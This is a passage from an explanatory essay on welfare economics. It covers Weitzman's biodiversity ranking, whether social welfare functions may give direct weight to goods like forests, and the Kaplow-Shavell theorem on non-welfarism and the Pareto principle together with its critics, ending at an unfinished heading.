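where Pj is the probability that species j survives and Vj is the direct utility of that species, for example because pandas are cute and goats give milk. (Weitzman writes Uj, but here U stands for the utility of a person.)

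Weitzman defines diversity by treating each species as a library and its genes as the books. Related species have many books in common. The diversity of a group of species is the number of different books across all the surviving libraries.

Suppose two related lizards have 80 books in common and 20 each that no other species has. A third reptile has 60 books, all of them unique. The first lizard and the third reptile each have a 50 per cent chance of survival, and the second lizard has a 90 per cent chance. These chances are independent, and a place on the ark raises a species' chance to 90 per cent.

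- Boarding the third reptile saves 0.4 × 60 = 24 books on average.
- Boarding the first lizard saves 0.4 × 20 = 8 of its own books. It also matters for the 80 shared books, but only in the 10 per cent of cases where the relative dies out, which adds 0.4 × 0.1 × 80 = 3.2. The total is 11.2.

The lizard has the larger library, but most of it is probably safe in another building.

Weitzman turned this into a simple ranking, which Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains for general readers:

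Rj = (Dj + Vj) × ΔPj / Cj.

Dj is the distinctiveness of the species, ΔPj is the improvement in its chance of survival and Cj is the cost. Noah boards species in descending order of R until the budget runs out. In the example, D is 60 for the third reptile and 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 28 for the lizard. If people value the lizard at 40 and the third reptile at nothing, and both cost the same, the lizard boards first, since 28 + 40 is more than 60.

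The rule is an approximation that assumes one species' survival does not affect another's. If a predator eats only one prey species, protecting the predator alone is pointless, and the ranking can change.

Whether D is a direct term depends on why diversity matters, since the mathematics is the same either way. The Conversation's *Resources to save every creeping thing of the earth are limited* attributes to Weitzman the view that biodiversity is both useful to people and valuable in itself. But the library comparison also fits something that people may want to use later. The textbook chapter *The Value of Biodiversity* (Oxford University Press) calls the possibility of future benefits, such as new medicines, option value. If D stands only for option value, diversity is a cause of human utility and Weitzman's objective is welfarist. If Noah would still save the odd reptile knowing that nobody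 would ever use or care about its genes, D is a direct term.

Someone also has to decide how many books are worth one unit of human enjoyment. The formula gives D and V equal weight, but equal weight is meaningful only once both are on a common scale. In *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, Metrick and Weitzman (1998) considered the "fuzziness of the objective function" the core issue in the field.

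### Counting animals or counting nature

A function can also make room for non-human life by adding animals to the list of individuals. If a forest has m animals, and Aj is how well off animal j is, the sum becomes

U1 + ... + Un + A1 + ... + Am.

A social welfare function that also counts animals' welfare is still welfarist. It ranks two states equally if each person and animal is as well off in one as in the other. With an added term for nature itself, the function can rank one of those states above the other.

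The two approaches may support opposite policies. Suppose goats on an island are eating the last seedlings of a tree that grows nowhere else. Killing the goats makes them worse off, and the tree has no feelings to weigh against their loss. The cull therefore lowers the longer sum unless people or other animals benefit enough, but it may raise the value of a function with a direct term for the tree species. If the forest disappears but its animals live equally well in a sanctuary, the term for nature falls, while the sum of utilities need not.

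Another difference is that concern for individual animals gives the last ten frogs of a species the same weight as ten common frogs with similar lives, because a species is not an individual that fares well or badly. A 1999 article in the magazine Choices divides the reasons for conserving species into benefits to human society and ecological rights. Concern for individual animals fits neither group well.

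Livermore, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, defends heteric welfarism, a position between the two that values the diversity of subjective experience, and formalises that diversity with Weitzman's measure. If bats experience the world in a way that no other animal does, their extinction would be a loss beyond the harm to each bat. A tree presumably experiences nothing, so it would not count. Variety is a property of the whole collection of experiences, not part of any individual's utility, so it needs its own term in the social welfare function.

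### Counting the same concern twice

Economists already have a name for caring about a forest that one never intends to visit. Bartkowski describes existence value as the utility people get from knowing that a species or an ecosystem exists. He distinguishes it from bequest value, which comes from knowing that future generations will be able to benefit. Both are utilities of people alive now, so a welfarist function already includes them. Suppose

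Ui = mi + ai z,

where mi and z stand for money and the forest as before, and ai is what the forest is worth to person i for any reason, including its mere existence. Adding a direct term bz to the sum of utilities gives

F = Σ mi + (Σ ai)z + bz.

Ten villagers would each give up 2 to keep the forest, so together they value it at Σ ai = 20. Keeping it costs 25, so the villagers would rather have the money. But if the government also gives the forest a value of b = 10 in its own right, the total is 30, and the government keeps the forest.

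If an official got the 10 from a survey of how much the villagers care about the forest, it is already part of the 20 and has been counted twice. Without the double counting, the government would have given up the forest. If the 10 instead stands for value the forest has whether or not anyone likes it, one can still object to including it, but on ethical grounds, because nothing has been counted twice.

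Double counting is easy because people do not separate their reasons for wanting to preserve a species. Weitzman's *What to Preserve* (1993) gives the example of the whooping crane, which people say they want to save for the sake of diversity when they often mean that it is beautiful or majestic. Weitzman counts such qualities as direct benefits and uses "diversity" only for dissimilarity. If a survey asks what people would pay for "biodiversity", their answers may mix the two, and adding D to those answers would then count part of the same concern twice.

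The case is harder when people value the forest *because* they think it has value in its own right. A villager may offer 2 out of conviction and get no pleasure from the trees. If Ui measures how highly she ranks each state, ai already includes her conviction, and a direct term based on the same conviction counts it twice. If Ui measures only how well off she is, her conviction may not belong in ai. A direct term is then the natural place for it, though the government still has to decide whether she is right.

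The case against a direct term is strongest when people know the facts and the sum already includes their existence values for the forest. The extra weight then makes them give up other things for a value they do not share. No purchase or survey could reveal the correct b, whereas ai can at least be estimated, though those estimates are also contested. Bartkowski cites a proposal to restrict economic valuation to the uses of nature, and notes that it is often unclear what the other values include.

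The case for a direct term is that existence value depends on who happens to care. If the village's population doubles and the newcomers feel the same, Σ ai rises from 20 to 40, although the forest has not changed. A beetle that nobody has heard of has an existence value of zero. Better information might correct that, but people could learn about the beetle and remain indifferent. Anyone who thinks its extinction would still be a loss needs a direct term to express this.

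Health raises the same problem. Brouwer and colleagues note the objection that adding anything "extra" risks double counting if utility already includes everything that matters to people. Most patients mind being ill, so a function that adds QALYs to their utilities counts much of their illness twice. There is little overlap for the man who has grown used to his wheelchair, because the loss of health barely lowers his utility. An agency that adds the same k for every QALY treats both cases alike. If adaptation is its reason for counting health separately, it should add the most weight where a loss of health lowers utility least.

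## When must a social ranking depend on utilities alone?

The direct terms for school milk, health and forests all violate Pareto indifference. For Bergson's E, satisfying Pareto indifference is equivalent to having the welfarist form W(U1, ..., Un). Later theorems extend this equivalence to rankings not expressed in numbers and to aggregation rules. They also show which other conditions a function with a direct term can still meet.

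### A single ranking

The version for a single ranking goes back to Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark's *A Welfarist Proof of Arrow's Theorem* (1990). It applies to a complete and transitive social ranking of states, where the utilities in each state are written as a list, such as (10, 10). Pareto indifference holds if and only if the lists can be ranked so that any two states have the same order in the social ranking as their lists have in the ranking of lists.

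The proof in *Anonymous Single-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2004) is short and works for any number of states. If a ranking of utility lists determines the social ranking of states, two states with the same list must tie, because a list is as good as itself. For the converse, suppose that Pareto indifference holds. Call list u at least as good as list v if some state with list u is socially at least as good as some state with list v. This definition could fail only if the answer depended on which states we picked.

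Suppose states x and x′ both have utility list u, states y and y′ both have utility list v, and x is at least as good as y. By Pareto indifference, x′ ties with x, and y ties with y′. By transitivity, x′ is then at least as good as y′, so the ranking of u and v doesn't depend on which states we use to compare them. The ranking of lists is complete and transitive because the ranking of states is.

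The result fails without transitivity, as an example with three states shows. Two people each have a utility of 10 whether the forest is kept or felled, and in a third state they have 12 and 9. Society is indifferent between the first two states, but it prefers keeping the forest to the third state, and the third state to felling the forest. Pareto indifference holds, since society ranks the only two states with equal utility lists as equal. But no ranking of utility lists fits these preferences, because (10, 10) would have to be both better and worse than (12, 9).

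Welfarism in this sense may mean very little. Pareto indifference applies only to states with identical lists of utilities, and there may be no two such states. Suppose an official must choose between keeping the forest, with utilities (9, 10), and felling it, with utilities (10, 9). He considers only the trees and keeps the forest. His ranking is still formally welfarist because it puts the list (9, 10) above the list (10, 9), and we cannot tell from the ranking alone whether he values forests or favours the second person. Blackorby and colleagues have the same difficulty with a rule that favours someone who works hard in every available state. To learn whether her effort is the reason, we need to know how the rule would treat her if she were lazy.

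### Varying the facts as well as the utilities

The usual theorem about aggregation rules lets utilities vary from profile to profile but holds all other facts fixed. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, find it implicit in d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) and explicit in Hammond (1979), while *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* credits d'Aspremont and Gevers together with Sen. The forest never changes in that setting, so the theorem cannot distinguish between the official's two possible motives.

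*Multi-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2004) therefore lets both kinds of information vary. Each profile consists of the utility functions U = (U1, ..., Un) and the non-welfare information K = (K0, K1, ..., Kn). K0 gives the social facts about each alternative, such as whether the press is free. Ki gives the facts about person i, such as how long she lives or whether she likes classical music. Facts about a forest belong in K0, and a person's years of healthy life belong in Ki.

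In this framework an alternative is only a label to which each profile attaches utilities and facts. It cannot be a complete description of a social state, because such a description already settles whether the forest stands. Blackorby and colleagues acknowledge an objection to this in their single-profile article. If the alternatives are whole histories of the world, their utilities and facts cannot change, so there is only one profile.

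The theorem has three conditions.

- Unlimited domain: the rule produces a ranking for every logically possible combination of utilities and non-welfare facts.
- Pareto indifference: this now has to hold in every profile.
- Independence: if two profiles agree on the utilities and the non-welfare facts of x and y, the rule ranks x and y the same way in both.

This form of independence lets non-welfare facts count. The forest function F = U1 + U2 + 3z satisfies it, because the scores of x and y depend only on the utilities in x and y and on whether the forest stands in each. F also satisfies unlimited domain, because it is defined for every profile. Neither condition is welfarist by itself, but if we add Pareto indifference, the facts in K cannot affect the ranking.

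An example with four alternatives, x, y, a and b, and four profiles shows why. In profile 1 the forest stands in x but not in y, and in profile 4 it stands in y but not in x. The utilities in x and y do not change from profile to profile.

| Profile | x | y | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 10), forest | (12, 9), no forest | anything | anything |
| 2 | (10, 10), forest | (12, 9), no forest | (10, 10), no forest | (12, 9), forest |
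| 3 | (10, 10), no forest | (12, 9), forest | (10, 10), no forest | (12, 9), forest |
| 4 | (10, 10), no forest | (12, 9), forest | anything | anything |

Suppose the rule puts x above y in profile 1.

1. Profiles 1 and 2 agree on x and y, so by independence x is above y in profile 2.
2. In profile 2, x and a have the same utilities, and so do y and b. By Pareto indifference x ties with a, and y ties with b, so a is above b.
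3. Profiles 2 and 3 agree on a and b, so a is above b in profile 3.
4. In profile 3, x again ties with a, and y with b, so x is above y.
5. Profiles 3 and 4 agree on x and y, so x is above y in profile 4.

The forest has moved from x to y without changing their order. The argument also works if the rule ranks y first or ranks the two equally, and it works for any other non-welfare facts. Unlimited domain allows us to use profiles 2 and 3. If there are only three alternatives, Blackorby and colleagues use the third one twice, first to change the facts about y and then to change those about x.

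The forest function fails at the second step. In profile 2 it scores x at 23, y at 21, a at 20 and b at 24, so it ranks x above y but b above a.

Similar reasoning shows that the labels of the alternatives do not matter either, a property called strong neutrality. If x and y have the same two lists of utilities in one profile as a and b have in another, the rule must rank x against y as it ranks a against b. A single ranking of lists therefore orders the alternatives in every profile. The official who kept the forest would now have to favour the second person even if that meant felling it.

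### Could a rule drop a different condition?

A rule can satisfy Pareto indifference and still take forests into account if it violates independence. Suppose a rule ranks alternatives by total utility when the forest stands in at least half of them, and otherwise by the utility of the worst-off person. Two alternatives always tie if each person has the same utility in both, so Pareto indifference holds. But the rule ranks utilities of (12, 9) above (10, 10) when it uses totals, and below when it uses the worst-off person. The order of these two alternatives therefore depends on whether the forest stands in other alternatives. This would be an odd way to show concern for a forest, and Blackorby and colleagues find such inconsistency hard to defend.

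Restricting the domain can also allow a social ranking to depend on non-welfare facts. Blackorby and colleagues give an example with two people and four alternatives, where the only non-welfare fact is whether the first person is fat or thin. They allow only two patterns of this fact, and in each alternative he is fat under one pattern and thin under the other. The rule adds up the two utilities under one pattern, but counts the worse-off person's utility three times under the other. Because no alternative has the same facts under both patterns, independence never requires the rankings under the two patterns to agree. The rule therefore meets the remaining conditions without being welfarist.

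One might object that unlimited domain includes combinations that seem impossible, such as an extreme disability together with the highest level of well-being. Blackorby and colleagues reply that the profiles are there to test the rule, so it is useful to include unlikely ones. The objection is stronger for health than for the forest. Health is part of most people's well-being, so the two cannot vary independently, whereas a remote forest may survive or be destroyed at almost any level of human well-being.

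### Ranking utilities and goods together

An extended social welfare function that satisfies unlimited domain and independence must therefore violate Pareto indifference. It can still satisfy a weaker version that applies only to alternatives with the same z. *Intertemporal Social Evaluation* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2005) calls this conditional Pareto indifference and applies it to birth dates and lengths of life. Together with unlimited domain, independence and anonymity, it yields a single ranking of combinations of utilities, birth dates and lifetimes.

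Anonymity here means that the social ranking stays the same if people swap both their utilities and the facts about them. A rule may therefore give extra weight to long lives, provided it does so whoever lives them, but it may not favour anyone by name.

The same proof works with a good z in place of the birth dates and lifetimes, since z is formally like the utility of one more person. The result is a ranking of pairs (u, z), where u is a list of utilities. Strong neutrality applies to these pairs, so the ranking doesn't depend on the labels of the alternatives or on any fact outside u and z. Representing the ranking by a numerical function F(u, z) requires further conditions, as does giving that function the additive form W(u) + g(z). *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) sets out these conditions for utilities alone, and z can be added mathematically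 as one more component.

Continuity ensures that small changes do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. By a theorem that Gérard Debreu published in 1954, any continuous ranking can be represented by a function that gives better outcomes higher numbers. If the area of forest can vary by any amount, no such function exists for a rule that always ranks more forest higher and uses utilities only to break ties. Under that rule, even an extra square millimetre of trees would outweigh any amount of human misery. With no extra area, utilities break the tie and the order suddenly reverses.

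Separability requires that whatever stays the same in a comparison should not affect its result. If a policy changes only the forest and the first person's utility, its ranking must not depend on how well off the second person is. If it changes only utilities, its ranking must not depend on the forest. Suppose that this holds for every group of components, that there are at least three of them, and that social welfare rises with each. A theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman (1968) then gives the additive form. With anonymity, the ranking follows

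w(U1) + ... + w(Un) + g(z),

where w and g are increasing functions. Two people and a forest are enough for this result.

Even when the forest's value is added separately, the loss of utility it can offset depends on how much utility the affected person has. Let w be the square root, and let the forest add 1 to the total. Keeping the forest then offsets a loss of up to 19 for a person with utility 100, since √100 − √81 = 1, but only up to 7 for a person with utility 16, since √16 − √9 = 1.

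These conditions are stronger than the form W(u) + g(z) requires. The function min(U1, U2) + 3z, which adds the forest to the utility of the worst-off person, has that form but violates separability. Suppose that keeping the forest lowers the first person's utility from 12 to 8. If the second person's utility is 20, the scores are 11 with the forest and 12 without it. If the second person's utility is 8, they are 11 and 8. Whether the forest should be kept therefore depends on the second person's utility, even though that utility is the same either way. Someone who cares only about the worst-off may think this is right, and will then reject separability rather than the forest term.

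Facts about particular people enter the sum differently, through each person's own term. In the intertemporal article, Blackorby and colleagues arrive at a sum of terms h(ui, si, li), where si and li are person i's birth date and length of life. Economists often use a special case that discounts by date of birth. With a discount factor of one half, a person born one period later counts half as much. Two alternatives can then rank differently because of birth dates, even if each person has the same lifetime utility in both. Blackorby and colleagues reject this practice because it, too, violates Pareto indifference.

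### Weak Pareto when the good stays the same

We can weaken weak Pareto in the same way as Pareto indifference. Weak Pareto at fixed z is the condition that if everyone is better off in x than in y, *and z is the same in both*, then x is socially better than y. For birth dates and lifetimes, Blackorby and colleagues use a slightly stronger version that applies whenever at least one person gains and nobody loses.

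The forest function passes. If the forest stands in both alternatives or in neither, the terms 3z cancel, and the difference in F is

(U1(x) − U1(y)) + (U2(x) − U2(y)),

which is positive if both people are better off in x. The same holds for any F that rises with the utilities at each level of z. A government can therefore give the forest a direct term and still accept every unanimous improvement that leaves the forest as it is.

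The more z contains, the less this guarantees. If z is one forest, most decisions about taxes, schools and roads leave it unchanged, so the condition applies to them. In Pazner's formula for merit goods, the direct term can depend on how much of every good each person consumes. If people's utilities depend on nothing else, nobody can be better off in one of two alternatives with the same consumption than in the other, so the condition never applies.

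It also does not apply when z itself changes. If cutting down the forest would raise each person's utility from 10 to 11, F is 22 without the forest and 23 with it, so society keeps the forest although both people would be better off without it. Kaplow and Shavell proved that this kind of conflict is general.

### Must every improvement be better for somebody?

The main argument for Pareto indifference starts from the political theorist Robert Goodin's principle that if one alternative is socially better than another, it must be better for at least one person. *In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2002) calls this principle minimal individual goodness.

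Minimal individual goodness implies Pareto indifference. If everyone is equally well off in x and y, nobody is better off in either, so neither is socially better. Since the ranking is complete, they tie. The principle also implies that if some people gain and nobody loses, the change is not for the worse. Conversely, these two consequences together imply minimal individual goodness. If nobody is better off in x than in y, then either everyone is equally well off and the alternatives tie, or someone is better off in y and y is at least as good as x. Either way, x is not socially better.

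Blackorby and colleagues warn that without minimal individual goodness, society may recommend "empty gestures" that benefit nobody and perhaps harm everybody. This is a strong objection to a direct term for school milk if the milk leaves no child better off. It is weaker against a direct term for the forest, because a defender can reply that keeping the forest is no empty gesture when the forest is still there afterwards. Minimal individual goodness excludes this reply by recognising only benefits to individuals, but whether only those benefits count is the point in dispute. Blackorby and colleagues note that welfarists often count sentient animals too, so a sanctuary for frogs need not be an empty gesture even if no human gains.

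The argument also depends on what the utilities measure. If Ui is satisfaction with life, a cure that lets the man who has grown used to his wheelchair walk again might leave every Ui unchanged, and Pareto indifference would then imply that the cure was no improvement. Few people would accept this. Blackorby and colleagues instead want an account of well-being that covers every aspect of a good life, and they admit that their conditions would lose much of their appeal without one.

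They recommend two philosophers' accounts of well-being. James Griffin lists elements of a good life, including health, liberty, understanding, accomplishment and good relationships, and lets their importance vary from person to person. Wayne Sumner identifies well-being with happiness, understood as satisfaction with one's life, but relies on people's own judgements only when those judgements are informed and autonomous. On Griffin's account, health and education can count through a person's utility even if that person has learned to do without them, so they need no direct term in the social welfare function.

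The forest is harder to include in anyone's well-being. Blackorby and colleagues are drawn to the view that a person is equally well off in any two alternatives that give her the same experiences, although their theorem does not require it. On that view, a forest that does not affect anyone's experience cannot make anyone better off. One could instead count "living in a world with forests" as good for everyone. But Blackorby and colleagues prefer subjective accounts, on which a person's good depends at least partly on her own attitudes, and the two people in the forest example care only about money.

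Governments rarely have utility data as comprehensive as the argument requires. An agency may know people's incomes and their answers to a survey on life satisfaction, but little about their autonomy or their relationships. It may have a reason to add a term for health even if it accepts minimal individual goodness, because its figures for Ui leave out part of what makes people better off. If it later finds a better measure of well-being, it should reduce that term. That would give it no reason to reduce a term for the forest that was never meant to stand for anyone's well-being.

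## Does direct weight on a good conflict with what everyone prefers?

The forest function ranks keeping the forest above felling it when each person would gain only a little from felling, even though both prefer to fell it. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved that, given two assumptions, every social welfare function that isn't welfarist conflicts with Weak Pareto in at least one case. Their targets included the principles that rewards should follow merit and that the punishment should fit the crime. In their 2004 reply to critics, which has the same title, they conclude that nobody who endorses the Pareto principle can accept any non-welfarist view.

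### The theorem and its proof

Let F be a numerical social welfare function for one set of people with given utility functions. The assumptions are:

- There is a divisible good, such as money, and everyone is better off when all of them receive more of it.
- F is continuous in that good, so a small enough addition to everyone's share changes F by as little as we like.

If F is not welfarist, there are two states such that everyone is better off in the first but F ranks the second higher. The proof takes four steps.

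1. Since F is not welfarist, it violates Pareto indifference. So there are states a and b in which each person is equally well off, Ui(a) = Ui(b), although F(a) > F(b).
2. Starting from b, give each person an extra amount ε of the divisible good, and call the new state b(ε). By the first assumption, everyone is better off in b(ε) than in b, and therefore also better off than in a.
3. By the second assumption, F(b(ε)) gets as close to F(b) as we like when ε shrinks. For a small enough ε it is still below F(a).
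4. For that ε, everyone is better off in b(ε) than in a, but F ranks a higher.

The first assumption is weak because it requires only one good of this kind. Money would not qualify if one villager cared only about being richer than his neighbour, since he would gain nothing when both received the same amount. Bread might still qualify. The good in the direct term can be indivisible, like the forest, which either stands or doesn't.

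In the forest example, each person has 10 in both a and b. Only a has the forest, so F is 23 in a and 20 in b. The third state is b with money added.

| Extra money each without the forest | F without the forest | F with the forest and 10 each | What both people prefer | What F ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 23 | indifferent | forest |
| 1 | 22 | 23 | money | forest |
| 1.5 | 23 | 23 | money | neither |
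| 2 | 24 | 23 | money | money |

F ranks the forest above what both people prefer whenever the extra money is less than 1.5 each. At exactly 1.5 it ranks the two states equally, which also breaks Weak Pareto. Above 1.5 the conflict disappears. There is also no conflict if one person would lose by the felling, because Weak Pareto then does not apply. The theorem proves that some conflict exists among all the states one could describe, but not that a government will ever face that particular choice.

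It also doesn't show that the conflict is large. In the forest function, the direct term can impose a unanimous loss of at most 3 in total. If 300 people cared only about money, a term of 3 could cost them at most 0.01 each. A government that wants to protect the forest when there is more to gain from giving it up needs a bigger term, which will also overrule people when they have more at stake. The subsidy on a merit good that left every identical citizen worse off by 2 was a conflict of this kind, and the example was not contrived.

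The proof also shows that anyone who accepts Weak Pareto and the two assumptions must accept Goodin's principle that a social improvement has to be better for somebody, and with it Pareto indifference. Suppose nobody is better off in x than in y. If everyone in y is given a little more money, Weak Pareto ranks the result above x. As the added amount shrinks to zero, continuity implies that y itself is at least as good as x, so x is not an improvement on y. Kotaro Suzumura's *Pareto principles from Inch to Ell* (2001) examines how the versions of the Pareto principle are related. According to Kaplow and Shavell, he derived it from an earlier version of their paper.

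### When the good cannot vary on its own

Step 1 needs two states in which everyone is equally well off and which F ranks differently. An (2023), in *A note on welfarist versus non-welfarist social welfare function*, builds a model in which a function that looks non-welfarist can be rewritten as a welfarist one, so that it obeys the Pareto principle after all. It is easy to construct a case of this kind. Suppose that people in a village care only about money, and that each of them drinks one litre of milk for every 10 of money she has. If the government adds 2 per litre, its objective is

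Σ(mi + 0.2mi) = 1.2 Σmi,

which is a function of utilities alone.

An concludes that Kaplow and Shavell were wrong to call a function non-welfarist exactly when it gives different numbers to two states with the same utilities. But their criterion follows from how W is constructed from Bergson's E, so An's objection can succeed only if we call a function non-welfarist because of how someone wrote it or why they chose it. The milk term also has no effect on the ranking, because a government that adds 2 per litre ranks every state the same way as one that adds nothing. Such a function satisfies Weak Pareto because the good affects it only through utility.

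People's own convictions can also prevent the conflict. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, observes that Kaplow and Shavell include moral preferences in utility. If just one person always prefers the outcome that a principle of fairness recommends, no unanimous preference can go against that principle. In the forest example, this person would have to rank every state as F does. A villager who merely likes trees is not enough, because we could compensate her for their loss and then give everyone a little more money, and the proof would still work.

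### Ranking without continuity

Howard Chang, a law professor, mainly objects to continuity. A rule that ranks states by total utility and uses the forest only to break ties illustrates his objection. The rule is not welfarist, because when everyone has a utility of 10 either way, it ranks having the forest above not having it. It satisfies Weak Pareto, because the total rises whenever everyone gains. But if each person gets even a hundredth of a cent for the trees, felling them jumps from ranking below keeping the forest to ranking above it, and continuity rules out such jumps.

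The forest has very little influence under this rule. If money comes in whole cents, the smallest possible difference between two totals is 0.01, and the rule gives the same ranking as U1 + U2 + 0.005z, in which the forest is worth half a cent to society. If money is perfectly divisible, no positive weight on the forest is small enough, and no numerical function can represent the ranking.

Chang argues that continuity is a strong condition even so, since it rules out some purely welfarist rules, such as leximin. Leximin compares the worst-off people first, and the next worst-off only if there is a tie. It ranks utilities of (5, 9) above (5, 8), but raising both utilities in the second list by 0.01 reverses the ranking, putting (5.01, 8.01) above (5, 9). Few people would call leximin irrational for this reason. Continuity is natural for someone who weighs all values on one scale, but not for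 someone who gives one value absolute priority over another.

Chang's own proposal gives fairness a larger role than breaking ties. It starts with any criterion that ranks the available states, such as the forest function. Everyone has a right to the state that this criterion ranks highest, and people can give up this right only if all of them prefer some other state.

| Option | Utilities | Total utility | Forest function |
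|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the forest | (10, 10) | 20 | 23 |
| Fell it and share the money equally | (11, 11) | 22 | 22 |
| Fell it and give most of the money to the first person | (13.5, 9) | 22.5 | 22.5 |

Total utility favours the unequal felling, and the forest function favours keeping the forest. Under Chang's procedure, the equal felling ranks first because both people would trade the forest for it. The unequal felling ranks below keeping the forest because the second person would refuse that trade. Keeping the forest here protects someone who would otherwise lose, which Chang thinks is the purpose of fairness. When everybody prefers the same option, he sees no dispute for fairness to settle.

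The procedure gives up independence as well as continuity. Suppose the forest burns down. The unequal division now scores 22.5 against 22 for the equal one, and the second person can no longer hold out for the forest. The ranking of the two divisions has reversed, although neither division has changed. Chang accepts this because whether people will waive a right depends on what they would get by insisting on it. This is a reasonable defence of bargaining rights but a less convincing account of why the forest matters, since the forest now counts only if somebody wants to use it as a bargaining position.

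Kaplow and Shavell call it odd that a trivial change can alter the whole basis for assessing a reform. Fairness plays no part if the reform leaves everyone better off, even if one person gains only a penny, but fairness may decide the matter if that person loses a penny instead. Chang replies that the two cases differ in kind, because society asks someone to sacrifice for others only in the second.

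Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, agrees that assuming continuity is problematic and proves the theorem using proximity preservation instead, a condition that stops small errors from being magnified. Woo considers it much weaker than any form of continuity and irresistible for careful evaluation. Small errors matter under the tie-breaking rule, because if a clerk records one villager's money a cent too high, the tie disappears and the forest no longer counts. But Chang had already answered a similar defence of continuity by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, arguing that we must decide how to rank states under full information before deciding how to cope with mistakes. An agency that works with estimates has more reason to accept Woo's condition than a philosopher describing an ideal.

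A strict order of priority can also put fairness first. The extended social ordering functions of Reiko Gotoh, Kotaro Suzumura and Naoki Yoshihara rank each allocation together with the rule that produced it, so the procedure can count as well as the result. Some of these functions give procedural fairness priority over efficiency, so a fair rule can rank above an unfair one even if everyone prefers what the unfair rule would give them. Chang's procedure never allows such a ranking. The functions that do give up Weak Pareto for comparisons between rules.

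### Different rankings for different societies

The theorem concerns one society at a time. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept it on those terms but deny that it establishes welfarism, which in social choice theory also requires the same ranking of utility lists for every profile. A method can use non-welfare information to choose a welfarist ranking for each society without overruling a unanimous preference in any of them.

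For example, a government might give double weight to whoever grew up in poverty. It then maximises 2U1 + U2 if that was the first person, and U1 + 2U2 if it was the second. If the options are utilities of (14, 8) and (10, 11), the first formula gives 36 and 31, and the second gives 30 and 32. The choice therefore depends on who grew up in poverty, which the utilities do not show. But both formulas rise when both people gain, so the government always satisfies Weak Pareto. Both are also continuous, so the theorem's second assumption holds too.

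Kaplow and Shavell accept the point but reply that it is irrelevant to their purpose. People who want the punishment to fit the crime want this to affect decisions within their own society, even when the choice is between two legal systems that leave everyone equally well off. Nobody who holds such a view would be satisfied if each society were purely welfarist and only the formula varied between societies. This reply is effective for the forest, which would still count for nothing whenever a society chose whether to fell it. It is less effective for someone who thinks that a poor childhood gives a person a stronger claim, because someone with that view wanted to change how much people's gains count, and the formula does so.

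Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2017), in *Optimal income taxation theory and principles of fairness*, develop this second use. When people differ in their tastes for work and leisure, someone has to choose how to make their utilities comparable, and principles of fairness can guide that choice. An ordinary social welfare function can then accommodate positions from egalitarianism to libertarianism. This approach preserves Pareto indifference, so the function still cannot include a direct term for the forest.

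### Fairness as a weight on each person's money

Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva went further in 2016 and did without a social welfare function. Their generalized social marginal welfare weights state directly how much society values one more dollar for each person. Let gi be person i's weight, and let ΔTi be the change in her tax under a small reform that leaves total revenue unchanged. The reform is desirable if

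Σ gi ΔTi < 0.

A utilitarian sets person i's weight, gi, equal to the extra utility she would get from another dollar. But the weight may also depend on how much tax she already pays, on her family background, or on how much she would have worked without taxes. Because all weights are positive, a small reform that makes everyone better off always passes the test, so fairness and the Pareto principle seem compatible.

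Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, argues that they fit only because nobody has combined the judgements into one ranking. His example uses libertarian weights, which are higher for people who have paid more tax. Three groups of equal size live on the East Coast, in the interior and on the West Coast. With his amounts multiplied by 100, a person who faces no tax on additional earnings earns 100 and has an effort cost of 50. A person who faces a tax rate of 100 per cent stops working. The example compares two tax policies.

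| | Tax per person, policy P | Tax per person, policy Q | Utility under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast | 50, as a lump sum | 0, because the rate is 100 per cent and nobody works | 0 |
| Interior | 0, because the rate is 100 per cent and nobody works | 50, as a lump sum | 0 |
| West Coast | 25, as a lump sum | 25, as a lump sum | 25 |

Someone on the East Coast is equally well off under P and Q. Under P she earns 100 and pays 50 in tax, and the effort of working offsets the other 50. Under Q she earns and pays nothing. People in the interior are also equally well off under both policies, but they work under Q and not under P. Both policies raise the same revenue. A very small lump sum then moves from each person on the East Coast to each person on the West Coast.

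1. Under P, people on the East Coast pay more tax and have the higher weight, so the transfer is bad. P is better than P with the transfer.
2. Under Q, people on the West Coast pay more tax, so the transfer is good. Q with the transfer is better than Q.
3. Everyone is indifferent between P and Q, so the two are equally good. Everyone is also indifferent between P with the transfer and Q with the transfer, so these are equally good as well.

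P is therefore better than P with the transfer, which is as good as Q with the transfer. Q with the transfer is better than Q, which is as good as P, so the ranking is circular.

Sher proves that this happens whenever a person's weight depends on something that can change while her utility stays the same. The weights are consistent if, for each type of person, they depend on utility alone. Giving double weight to people who had a poor childhood passes this test, since no tax reform changes anyone's childhood. Libertarian weights would pass it too if incomes were fixed, because a person's tax would then determine her utility. The proof assumes that extra income does not affect people's willingness to work. Sher believes, but has not proved, that a similar result holds without this assumption.

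A defender of the weights could reply that we need them only to find the best tax policy, not to rank every policy. Sher answers that calling a policy the best means comparing it with each of the others, and that we have no reason to trust those comparisons if they contradict one another. The objection to the weights is strong when a government makes a series of small reforms, because each reform could count as an improvement under the weights, or at least as no worse, and the series could still end at the original policy.

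Sher instead proposes a single objective that adds up people's utilities and subtracts a separate amount for how badly each tax violates a person's entitlements. Entitlements then have a direct term, as the forest does in F, and all comparisons are consistent because they come from one function. This objective may recommend a policy that leaves everyone slightly worse off, which Sher accepts as part of taking rights seriously.

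## Should unanimous preference ever be overridden?

Sher would leave everyone slightly worse off for the sake of entitlements, whereas Kaplow and Shavell would drop any principle that had this result. The choice between them depends on how much authority the Pareto conditions have. Even Amartya Sen, the best-known critic of these conditions, conceded in 1976 that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community cannot reject preferences that all its members hold. But he thought some unanimous preferences should not decide what society does, and other economists have described other such cases.

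### Food or torture

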